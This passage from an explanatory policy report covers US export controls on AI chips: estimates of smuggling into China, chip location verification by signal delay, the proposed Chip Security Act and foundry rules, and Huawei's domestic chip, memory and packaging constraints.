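Even a successful visit may prove little. The 136,000 chips Megaspeed imported would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers, spread over data centers in several countries. An officer who counts the machines in one building learns nothing about the others, and counting may not be enough even there, since dummy servers have allegedly been used.

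BIS therefore depends heavily on suppliers to turn away suspicious customers. Suppliers know more about their customers than an embassy officer does, but they also earn money from every sale they approve. Criminal penalties may deter suppliers' employees, who often live in the United States or travel there. Liaw faces up to 20 years in prison on the most serious charge, but Shao is believed to be in China and may never stand trial.

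## How diverted chips and rented access are tracked

No public record shows how many advanced chips smugglers have taken into China. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Jensen Huang acknowledged at his Senate hearing in December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips do reach China. Researchers use customs data, court papers and advertisements to estimate how many chips are smuggled. BIS and Nvidia check individual customers, and Congress may soon require tracking of exported chips. Rented chips are harder to monitor because they stay where the seller delivered them.

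### The traces that smuggling leaves

*Trade data.* A shipment from Malaysia to China should appear in both countries' customs records. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have a reason to hide such shipments from Malaysian customs but less reason to hide them from Chinese customs, because trading these chips is legal in China. At about $268,000 per server, the average in the C4ADS shipments, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 12,000 servers, or 95,000 chips.

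The gap could also have innocent causes. Customs offices generally record the country of origin for imports but the destination for exports, so a server built in Malaysia and shipped to Shanghai through Hong Kong might appear only in China's figures. Some of the servers may have contained no controlled chips. The method also misses smugglers who declare their cargo as something else in both countries.

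Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025 attributed 18 percent of revenue to customers billed in Singapore, although less than 2 percent came from goods shipped there. Many companies handle their invoices in Singapore for ordinary reasons, so the gap is weak evidence of smuggling.

*Resale.* The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers described their stock, server listings averaged around 1,200 chips and listings for individual cards around 400. These figures implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can exaggerate and two sellers can advertise the same server. Buyers may pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which indicates unmet demand, but a fall in that premium could mean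 either more smuggling or less interest in the chips.

*Court records.* Indictments give the most reliable details of individual schemes, often years late and only for schemes that investigators found.

*Data center capacity.* Investigators can also compare the number of chips a company bought with the number its data centers could run. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the missing 50,000 were Blackwell chips in eight-chip servers, they would draw about 90 megawatts at full load, before cooling. A power company would notice that much demand, so investigators could test a claim that the chips were running in another data center. They could not use power demand to rule out that the chips were in storage, where they would use no electricity.

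### The main estimates

CNAS estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90 percent range of 20,000 to 800,000. It multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sold. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much each vendor sold. Epoch AI, which reused much of this method, assumed 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the two low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ones gives 1.8 million.

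Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate. Its central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, which allows different chips to be counted together. Epoch combined two estimates of its own, using simulations that draw a random value for each uncertain number many thousands of times.

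For the first estimate, Epoch added up allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that may never have reached China, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption, that 25 percent of smuggling had been detected, gave an estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

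The detection rate is the weakest part of Epoch's estimate. Epoch based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, crimes that may have little in common with moving servers across borders. The total is 1.25 times the known amount if 80 percent of smuggling comes to light, but ten times the known amount if only 10 percent does. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for almost 90 percent of the allegations. Epoch calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, which seems too confident when 111,000 of the 282,000 rest on Megaspeed's unexplained gap.

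The second estimate starts from the Chinese market. Epoch multiplied the number of vendors by sales per vendor, as CNAS had, and allowed for buyers who import chips without a dealer, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. The published range comes from averaging them and is narrower than either estimate's own range, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

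| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 | Chips sold per vendor |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | CNAS's 2024 figure as the basis for 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Share of smuggling detected |

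The ChinaTalk estimate is by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter, which covers Chinese technology. It is lower than Epoch's partly because Epoch assumed that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which each count as more than one H100. The three estimates share data and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be. Hundreds of thousands of chips were probably smuggled, but the evidence doesn't strongly favor 400,000 over 800,000.

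None of these figures includes rented chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates how many chips are available to rent. From the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025, it subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that don't offer cloud services, and chips set aside for American AI labs. That leaves about 9 million for anyone to rent, which is a very high upper limit on what Chinese customers could use. Finding their actual share would take customer records, which is why ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for a "Know Your Customer" scheme that would require cloud companies to verify who their customers are.

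### Checks by officials and sellers

In an end-use visit, an officer goes to the declared site and compares the servers with the export papers, usually by serial number. Someone can move a serial number label to a dummy machine, so starting the server and reading the identity stored in each chip is a better check. Officers rarely have time to do this for thousands of chips.

US authorities have hidden location trackers in some shipments from companies including Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD, according to Boston Global Forum's *Trump’s Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which summarizes a Reuters report. A tracker can reveal a smuggling route and provide evidence for a prosecution. But it helps only with shipments that officials already suspect, and a smuggler who unpacks the servers may find it.

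Nvidia also inspects some buyers. In one case, a broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI still lists its 2,400 chips as diverted.

Nvidia tightened its screening in November 2026, during the Megaspeed scandal. It told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must also join a monitoring program to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia also began asking "neoclouds", companies that buy its chips mainly to rent them out, for lists of their customers and how much capacity each one needs. It can take chips back if a data center falls behind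 schedule, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. This may also reduce diversion, since chips stored until a data center is finished are easy to resell.

Nvidia can impose such terms because demand for its chips exceeds supply. But the revenue test is a poor substitute for the government's limit on rented computing power. If revenue is proportional to the number of chips, an operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still pass. Those 4,900 chips have a combined TPP of about 78 million, more than six times the limit.

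Tips from insiders could help with cases that no inspection would catch, because someone who has helped pack dummy servers knows more about the scheme than an officer who visits once a year. A Senate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that BIS collects, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*.

### What an operator knows about its tenants

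To comply with the remote access rule, an operator has to find out who is behind each tenant. It sees the name on the contract, the bank account used for payment and the internet addresses from which engineers log in. It can also look up the tenant's owners in a company register and require the tenant to certify who they are. But a holding company in a country with a secret company register can hide the parent company, and a VPN can make an engineer in Hangzhou appear to be in Tokyo. If the tenant is a reseller, the operator may not know who the real user is.

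An operator can tell training from a chatbot service by power use and network traffic, without reading the tenant's data, which is often encrypted. Training keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. A chatbot service gets busier when its users are awake and sends more data to the outside world. These patterns may not be enough to distinguish a recommender system, which the rule exempts, from a language model of similar size. For that, the operator would probably need the tenant's job records.

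An audit of the limit of 12 million TPP would be mostly bookkeeping. The auditor would list every chip in the data center, find out which tenant could use it at each moment, group tenants by ultimate parent, and add up the TPP. Suppose a lab in Hangzhou rents 500 H100s directly from the cloud company in Osaka. That is 7.9 million TPP, under the limit. If its gaming affiliate uses another 300 through a reseller in Dubai, the total is 12.7 million and the operator needs a license. The operator's books would show two unrelated customers, so the auditor would need the reseller's books as well.

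Some records are hard to fake all at once, because purchase invoices should match the chips on site and rental income should match the hours used. Electricity use is another check. 759 H100s, the smallest number that exceeds the limit, draw roughly one megawatt with their servers, so a landlord who knows only that a Chinese tenant's AI servers draw five megawatts can be fairly sure the tenant is over the limit.

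BIS has too few officers abroad for such audits, so it will probably rely on private auditors and on operators that want to keep buying chips. The work may continue even if BIS softens its interim rule, since the December defense bill would also require licenses for remote access, as Shepardson and Freifeld report.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Satellite navigation is of little use for finding AI chips because the signals are too weak to reach inside a data center and a smuggler can imitate them, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Most proposals therefore rely on measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message.

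A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signed number. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance. The server measures how long the round trip takes.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. In a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the signal has at most five to reach the chip, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers:

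greatest distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

Bends in the cables and processing time in the routers and the chip delay the reply, so the chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance the reply time allows. Someone cheating can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer.

For example, a chip's owner might declare that it is in Singapore, where there is also a landmark server. Hainan, China's southern island province, is about 2,000 kilometers away, and Hong Kong is about 2,600.

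| Round trip | Greatest distance | What the server can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | The chip is in or near Singapore, possibly in Malaysia or Indonesia |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | It could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, but not in China |
| 25 milliseconds | 2,500 km | It could be in Hainan, or in Singapore on a slow connection |
| 40 milliseconds | 4,000 km | It could also be in Hong Kong, Shenzhen or Shanghai |

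A chip in Hong Kong would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer over fiber, so it could not reply in 10 milliseconds. A smuggler might use radio or laser links, which carry signals at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond. A chip could then reply within 10 milliseconds from up to 1,500 kilometers away, but Hainan is farther than that.

One slow reply from a chip proves little, but consistently slow replies are reason to inspect it in person. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that deliberately delaying replies would leave a suspiciously wide range of possible locations. More landmark servers would narrow the range, but accuracy is still about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*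 (2026). This can distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but often not from Johor, just across the strait.

More seriously, the method can't show who is using a chip, so a server in Singapore that responds in two milliseconds may be training a model for a lab in Beijing. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or behind a strict firewall. If 1 percent of a million exported chips were offline for ordinary reasons, BIS would have 10,000 unresponsive chips to account for.

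Someone who extracted the secret key could also put it in a computer in Singapore, which would answer while the real chip worked in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. In small tests, this method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. The results are promising, but they don't show whether the method works on a million chips as they age, or against someone trying to imitate a chip's hardware differences.

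### Nvidia's software and the case for a central system

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service already covers more than 100,000 data center chips, using server operating data and signal delay to judge whether they are at authorized sites (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026)). The service currently covers fewer chips than Megaspeed alone imported. When Nvidia first described it in late 2025, installing it was optional. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would make the free service compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date.

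The announcement weakened the industry's argument that tracking might be impossible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the act, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The software's existence supports Foster's account, but running it for willing customers is easier than making it withstand tampering by a smuggler who has the server and plenty of time.

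CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, compares tracking methods on accuracy, security, how well regulators can verify the results, and how easily they can repeat the process. CSET prefers a central system of signal-delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. The cost would be manageable but not trivial, and CSET warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

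CSET also recommends that one organization keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. Otherwise the first seller may lose track of the chip, and the third may not know about the duty to report. CSET also wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmark servers, so that Nvidia isn't responsible for reporting on customers it hopes to sell to again.

### The Chip Security Act

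The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip measures in the pending defense bill, would require some form of checking. Senator Tom Cotton's version, introduced in May 2025, defined a "chip security mechanism" only generally, as any software, hardware or physical measure for security (U.S. Congress). Representative Bill Huizenga's June 2026 amendment to the House defense bill is much more detailed (U.S. House of Representatives). The December bill keeps the basic requirement that companies track their chips, though negotiators may have changed some of the details below.

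Under the amendment, the Commerce Department could choose among several mechanisms and vary them by region or company:

- regular inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from an American or other approved company that it can account for all its chips
- signal-delay checks using a trusted landmark server
- any other method that gives strong evidence against diversion

Microsoft could therefore vouch for its own chips in Johor, while a Malaysian neocloud nearby might have to install tracking software. The amendment covers AI chips and computers for data centers when companies export, reexport or transfer them abroad. It apparently would not cover chips already installed abroad unless they changed hands or moved.

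The department would have 210 days to report its plan to Congress, 270 to propose regulations and a year to finish them. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, the requirement could begin as late as December 2027. Stronger mechanisms would follow a second study, and companies might not have to adopt them until the end of 2030. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post about an earlier version of the bill by a self-described non-expert, calls these deadlines far too long and objects that inspections need only be "periodic". The second criticism is a good one, and the June amendment uses the same word. An operator who knows the date of a visit can prepare for it, although the department could require surprise visits in its regulations.

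The department could also keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and user. It could waive the whole requirement if tracking harmed both American companies' competitiveness and national security, and if the department's other powers were not enough to deal with foreign rivals. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### Objections and replies

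Critics worry first about security. Hoefer argues in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking would create new vulnerabilities and impose major costs on trusted American companies without stopping much smuggling. He prefers better vetting of customers and resellers. Any software that answers outside messages does give attackers something to probe. Supporters reply that the chips already have much of what tracking needs. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes building the checks into the chips' existing "confidential computing" features, which protect data while a chip is working on it. It also argues that a smuggler supplying a big data center would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

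Nvidia has said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its products. A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it from working outside an approved area. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, responds that the act explicitly forbids such features. That overstates the June amendment, which says only that nothing in the section directs the department to require them and leaves the department's other powers untouched. An actual prohibition would reassure foreign buyers more, and supporters would still get everything they say they want.

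Tracking systems differ in how much they reveal. A delay measurement alone gives a rough distance and reveals nothing about the data on the chip. Fleet Intelligence also collects operating data, and Seyfferth's *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (2026) discusses what companies that rent the chips should clarify about it. A central record of every chip and user would be even more sensitive, because rival companies and foreign spies would like to read it. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Washington think tank CSIS asks whether such measures would preserve trust in American technology abroad.

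China's government has used tracking as an argument against Nvidia. Its internet regulator summoned the company over the H20 in July 2025, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and alleging that the chips could be located and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Beijing published no technical evidence, and it had a commercial reason to encourage suspicion because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. But two weeks later, a report that US authorities were hiding trackers in shipments made the broader worry about US tracking harder to dismiss.

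In July 2026, the Chinese embassy complained publicly about the three chip bills in more general terms. It warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains and accused Washington of politicizing trade, according to Chow. Open software that outside experts could inspect might reassure a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil, but it probably wouldn't satisfy the Chinese government.

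## Chinese-made chips and the controls on making them

A Chinese company can buy domestic chips instead of smuggling or renting Nvidia's. Huawei sells a line called Ascend, and Alibaba designs one called Zhenwu. To replace Nvidia, China needs a chip design, a factory that can print very small circuits, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a way to package the processor and memory together, and software for developers. The United States and its allies restrict most of these, and the restrictions affect the factory and the memory much more than the rest.

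### Design and software

China has many capable chip designers. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, and TSMC made it until BIS's 2020 rule cut Huawei off. Chinese designers still depend on design software from three Western suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. BIS controls software and technology for gate-all-around transistors, a newer type that Chinese factories can't yet mass-produce, so this control hardly affects current Ascends. In May 2025 the US government went further and told the three suppliers to stop selling to China, but it lifted the ban in early July as part of a trade truce, too soon to show what a lasting ban would do.

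Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. CUDA is free to download, and US controls have not cut off China's access to it. Huawei is at a commercial disadvantage because customers have to adapt their code to its own system, CANN, and find the bugs that Nvidia's users found years ago. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training.

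### Small circuits and the machines that print them

Chip factories print circuits with light. The best machines available to Chinese factories use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, shone through a film of water ("immersion"). In one pass, they can print lines and gaps about 38 nanometers wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and can print lines and gaps about 13 nanometers wide. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China.

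The finest wires in a "7-nanometer" chip are about 20 nanometers wide. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes them with immersion machines by printing one layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. Every extra pass takes machine time, and a misalignment of a few nanometers can ruin the chip.

The October 2022 rule covered American chipmaking equipment, and BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised it a year later. SEMI (2026), the equipment industry's trade association, lists a 0 percent de minimis rule among the 2023 changes. This rule gave BIS jurisdiction over certain immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese factories if they contained any American content. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines that September.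 A year later, the Netherlands took over licensing of the older models that BIS had controlled through the 0 percent rule. In December 2024, BIS added foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools but exempted exports from countries including Japan and the Netherlands.

These controls have slowed SMIC but not stopped it. It has made 7-nanometer chips since 2022, though TSMC, Nvidia's supplier, is at least two generations ahead. SMIC's problem is yield, the share of dies that work. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's latest Ascend chips was close to 40 percent, double the figure a year earlier, and that the target was 60 percent.

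A standard wafer fits about 80 dies the size of the Ascend 910B's, roughly 665 square millimeters each. At a 40 percent yield, 32 of them work. The Ascend 910C needs two dies, so one wafer gives 16 chips. A 20 percent yield would give 8 chips, and a 60 percent yield would give 24. Raising the yield from 20 to 60 percent could therefore triple Huawei's output without new machines, which is one reason forecasts of that output differ so much.

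China is also working on its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government aimed for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

### How TSMC came to make Huawei's chips

Huawei got around SMIC's limits by using dies made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying it in 2020. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B, and TSMC informed the US government. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese designer with links to the cryptocurrency hardware maker Bitmain. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. It was not on the Entity List when it placed its orders, so its name would not have raised suspicion.

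Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* quotes an August 2026 letter in which John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called Sophgo a front company and said Huawei had obtained "millions" of dies this way. Outside estimates support that figure, with a March 2025 CSIS analysis putting it at more than two million and the research firm SemiAnalysis later putting it at 2.9 million. At two dies per chip, that is enough for 1 million to 1.45 million Ascend 910Cs, so a large part of Huawei's supposedly domestic output has probably come from Taiwan.

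TSMC could say that its customer had deceived it, although a die for an AI chip looks different from one for a phone. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC might face a US penalty of $1 billion or more.

### The foundry due diligence rule

In January 2025 BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List and issued the foundry due diligence rule. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs.

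Until then, foundries had relied largely on what their customers told them, and contracts could forbid them to study the design file. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as one warning sign, but it acknowledged in the new rule that smaller chips could also exceed the 3A090 thresholds. A customer could order dies just under the limit and have another company package several of them into one powerful chip.

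BIS therefore switched to facts that foundries and packaging companies can check themselves. The rule presumes that any logic chip made with a 16-nanometer or more advanced process falls under 3A090.a. As issued, it gave three ways to rebut that presumption: the chip's designer is approved or authorized, a foundry that does its own packaging outside China reports that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, or one of 24 approved packaging companies reports the same.

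BIS's initial list of approved designers named 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. An authorized designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, has no Chinese parent company, and lets the foundry send BIS quarterly reports on it.

The limit of 30 billion transistors rises in later years for chips without HBM. Authorized status is temporary. Designers have until December 31, 2026 to apply for approval, according to the Federal Register, and after that an applicant remains authorized for only 180 days.

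The presumption covers far more than AI chips, since phones and cars also use 16-nanometer logic. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* notes that a foundry might be unable to export a chip far below the performance thresholds because no acceptable party would vouch for it. This burdens small designers, but the old system had let through at least two million dies.

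Within months, BIS dropped the worldwide license requirement that the presumption relied on, which made enforcement uncertain. More than a year later, Moolenaar was still asking in his letter whether TSMC could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without these checks.

### What changed in November 2026

The November 2026 rule removed two of the three ways to rebut the presumption for many designers. A transistor count from the foundry or an approved packaging company no longer rebuts it if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China or another country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, Electronic Times, South Korea). Only the route through an approved or authorized designer remains.

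Suppose a Chinese company sets up a design firm in Singapore and orders dies with 29 billion transistors each from Samsung. Each die passes the old test, but three together have 87 billion transistors, more than an H100's 80 billion. Under the new rule, the Singapore firm must first get approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which will ask who owns the firm. BIS says this gives the government "critical oversight" of such companies.

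For designers in China, the change seems to affect much more than AI chips. They can't become approved or authorized, so CSIS had advised them to use approved packaging companies outside China. That option is now closed, and they appear to have no other way to rebut the presumption. Xiaomi's 2025 phone processor, which TSMC made, has 19 billion transistors, well under the old limit. A successor would now seem to need a license, which BIS could grant. Foundries may also ask BIS to soften the rule during the comment period.

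Six South Korean companies, including Samsung, are on the list of approved packaging companies. The newspaper expects them to lose business from small designers in Southeast Asia.

### Memory and packaging

An HBM stack consists of layered memory dies with thousands of vertical connections running through them. In December 2024 BIS began controlling HBM based on its bandwidth density, which is a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. Anything above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter needs a license for export to China. An HBM3 stack delivers 819 gigabytes per second from about 110 square millimeters, a density of 7.4, and even the older HBM2E reaches about 4.

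Huawei had stocked up before that. SemiAnalysis estimated its supply at 13 million memory stacks, mostly from Samsung. An Ascend 910C uses eight, so that would be enough for about 1.6 million chips, close to the number the TSMC dies could supply. In October 2025 TechInsights found TSMC dies and South Korean memory in the 910Cs it examined.

Once those stocks run out, Huawei will need Chinese HBM. In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, to produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 Ascend 910Cs. That forecast now looks too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet. Huawei sells chips with what it calls its own HBM, but hasn't said who makes it.

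Huawei's latest sales pitch suggests that memory is now the company's tightest constraint. In early December, Huawei presented a coming chip, the Ascend 960DT, to potential customers and asked them to supply their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*. A chipmaker with enough memory would have little reason to do this. Customers can't legally import advanced HBM without a license either, so they would need old stock, smuggled parts or a Chinese supplier.

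*Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (CNews, 2026) reported in September that Chinese makers had raised the prices of AI chips by up to 50 percent as memory became more expensive. The controls explain only part of the increase, because memory was scarce worldwide in 2026.

Huawei is trying to design around the problem. Peddie reports that its researchers will present a custom HBM in February 2027 with a 4,096-bit interface, twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard. A stack's bandwidth is the width of its interface times the speed of each connection:

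bandwidth in gigabytes per second = width in bits × gigabits per second per connection ÷ 8

HBM3 has 1,024 connections, each running at 6.4 gigabits per second, which gives the 819 gigabytes per second above. A stack with 4,096 connections would match that at 1.6 gigabits per second each, so slower memory dies could be used. But Huawei's researchers bond whole wafers together in five layers, and a bad die in any layer can spoil the stack. If 90 percent of the dies on each wafer work, only about 59 percent of the stacks will (0.9⁵). The paper describes a research design that has yet to be manufactured in volume.

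Packaging is less of an obstacle because it uses coarser features than chipmaking, Chinese companies already do a great deal of it, and the controls on packaging equipment are narrower. BIS has listed some Chinese packaging firms, but Chinese companies still join two large dies and eight memory stacks in each 910C.

### How many chips, and how good

Estimates of Huawei's output vary with what people count. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis expected around 800,000. Much of the gap probably comes from the TSMC dies, which increase the number of chips Huawei can ship but not the number China can make.

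Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Huawei also aimed to ship about 750,000 of the newer Ascend 950PR. The shortage of HBM is a good reason to doubt that Huawei met these plans in full.

Alibaba said in May 2026 that it had shipped 560,000 Zhenwu chips in total, many of them to its own cloud business. The Zhenwu 810E has 96 gigabytes of HBM, the same as Nvidia's H20. Alibaba didn't publish the chip's arithmetic speed at launch, so outsiders can't calculate its total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power used in the US rules.

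The table compares Huawei's figures with Nvidia's. Those for the 950 and 960 come from the plan that Huawei published in September 2025.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 780 × 16 = 12,480 | 3,200 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 × 8 = 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 × 8 = 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Ascend 960 (planned for late 2027) | 2,000 × 8 = 16,000 | 9,600 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
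| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The 910C has about a third of the B200's TPP and 40 percent of its memory bandwidth. It is closer to the H200, with 79 percent of the TPP and two-thirds of the bandwidth. The 950s have a lower TPP than the 910C, perhaps because Huawei wanted to get more chips from each wafer. If the 960 arrives on time, it will match the H200's TPP more than three years after the H200 went on sale. Its memory would be twice as fast as the H200's, but Huawei is asking customers to supply that memory.

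The 910C's TPP is also well above 4,800, the level at which a chip needs a license. Huawei's Ascend chips are hard to sell abroad because BIS warned in May 2025 that a company using one anywhere in the world might be breaking US law. BIS said Huawei had probably made the chips with American technology and without permission.

### Linking more chips, and the power it takes

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. Nvidia's comparable product in 2025, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72 Blackwell chips.

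| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit petaflops | 300 | 180 |
| Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 |

Huawei's system does 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's and has about twice the memory bandwidth. But SemiAnalysis estimates that it draws 3.9 times the power, or 2.3 times as much per petaflop. Some of that power goes to the nearly 7,000 optical transceivers that link its chips across 16 racks, and these sometimes fail. Nvidia fits its 72 chips into one rack and connects them with copper cables.

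The extra electricity that Huawei's system uses is affordable. Nvidia racks doing the same arithmetic would draw about 242 kilowatts, which is 317 kilowatts less. Over a year of constant use, the difference adds up to 2.8 million kilowatt-hours, or about $220,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The system itself reportedly costs around $8 million. China is also adding power plants much faster than the United States.

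The amount of silicon the system uses is a bigger problem. One CloudMatrix contains 768 large dies, compared with 144 in Nvidia's rack. Making those dies takes 24 wafers at SMIC's yield of 40 percent, and the system also needs 3,072 stacks of HBM. Linking so many chips gives Huawei a competitive machine, but it uses up advanced dies and HBM, both of which the controls have made scarce. Huawei plans to connect 8,192 of its 950DT chips in its next system.

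### The MATCH Act

SMIC can still import many chipmaking tools, and foreign engineers can still service some of its machines. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would restrict both by pressing allied governments to adopt stricter rules. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) describes a version that covers immersion DUV machines and support for those already in China, and gives allies 150 days to align their controls. If they don't, Washington could extend its own rules to their companies' equipment, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes.

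The support ban could hurt Chinese chipmakers sooner than a sales ban. They bought so many ASML machines ahead of earlier controls that China provided more than a third of the company's revenue in 2024. Those machines can keep working for years, but only with spare parts and adjustments that are hard to get from anyone but ASML.

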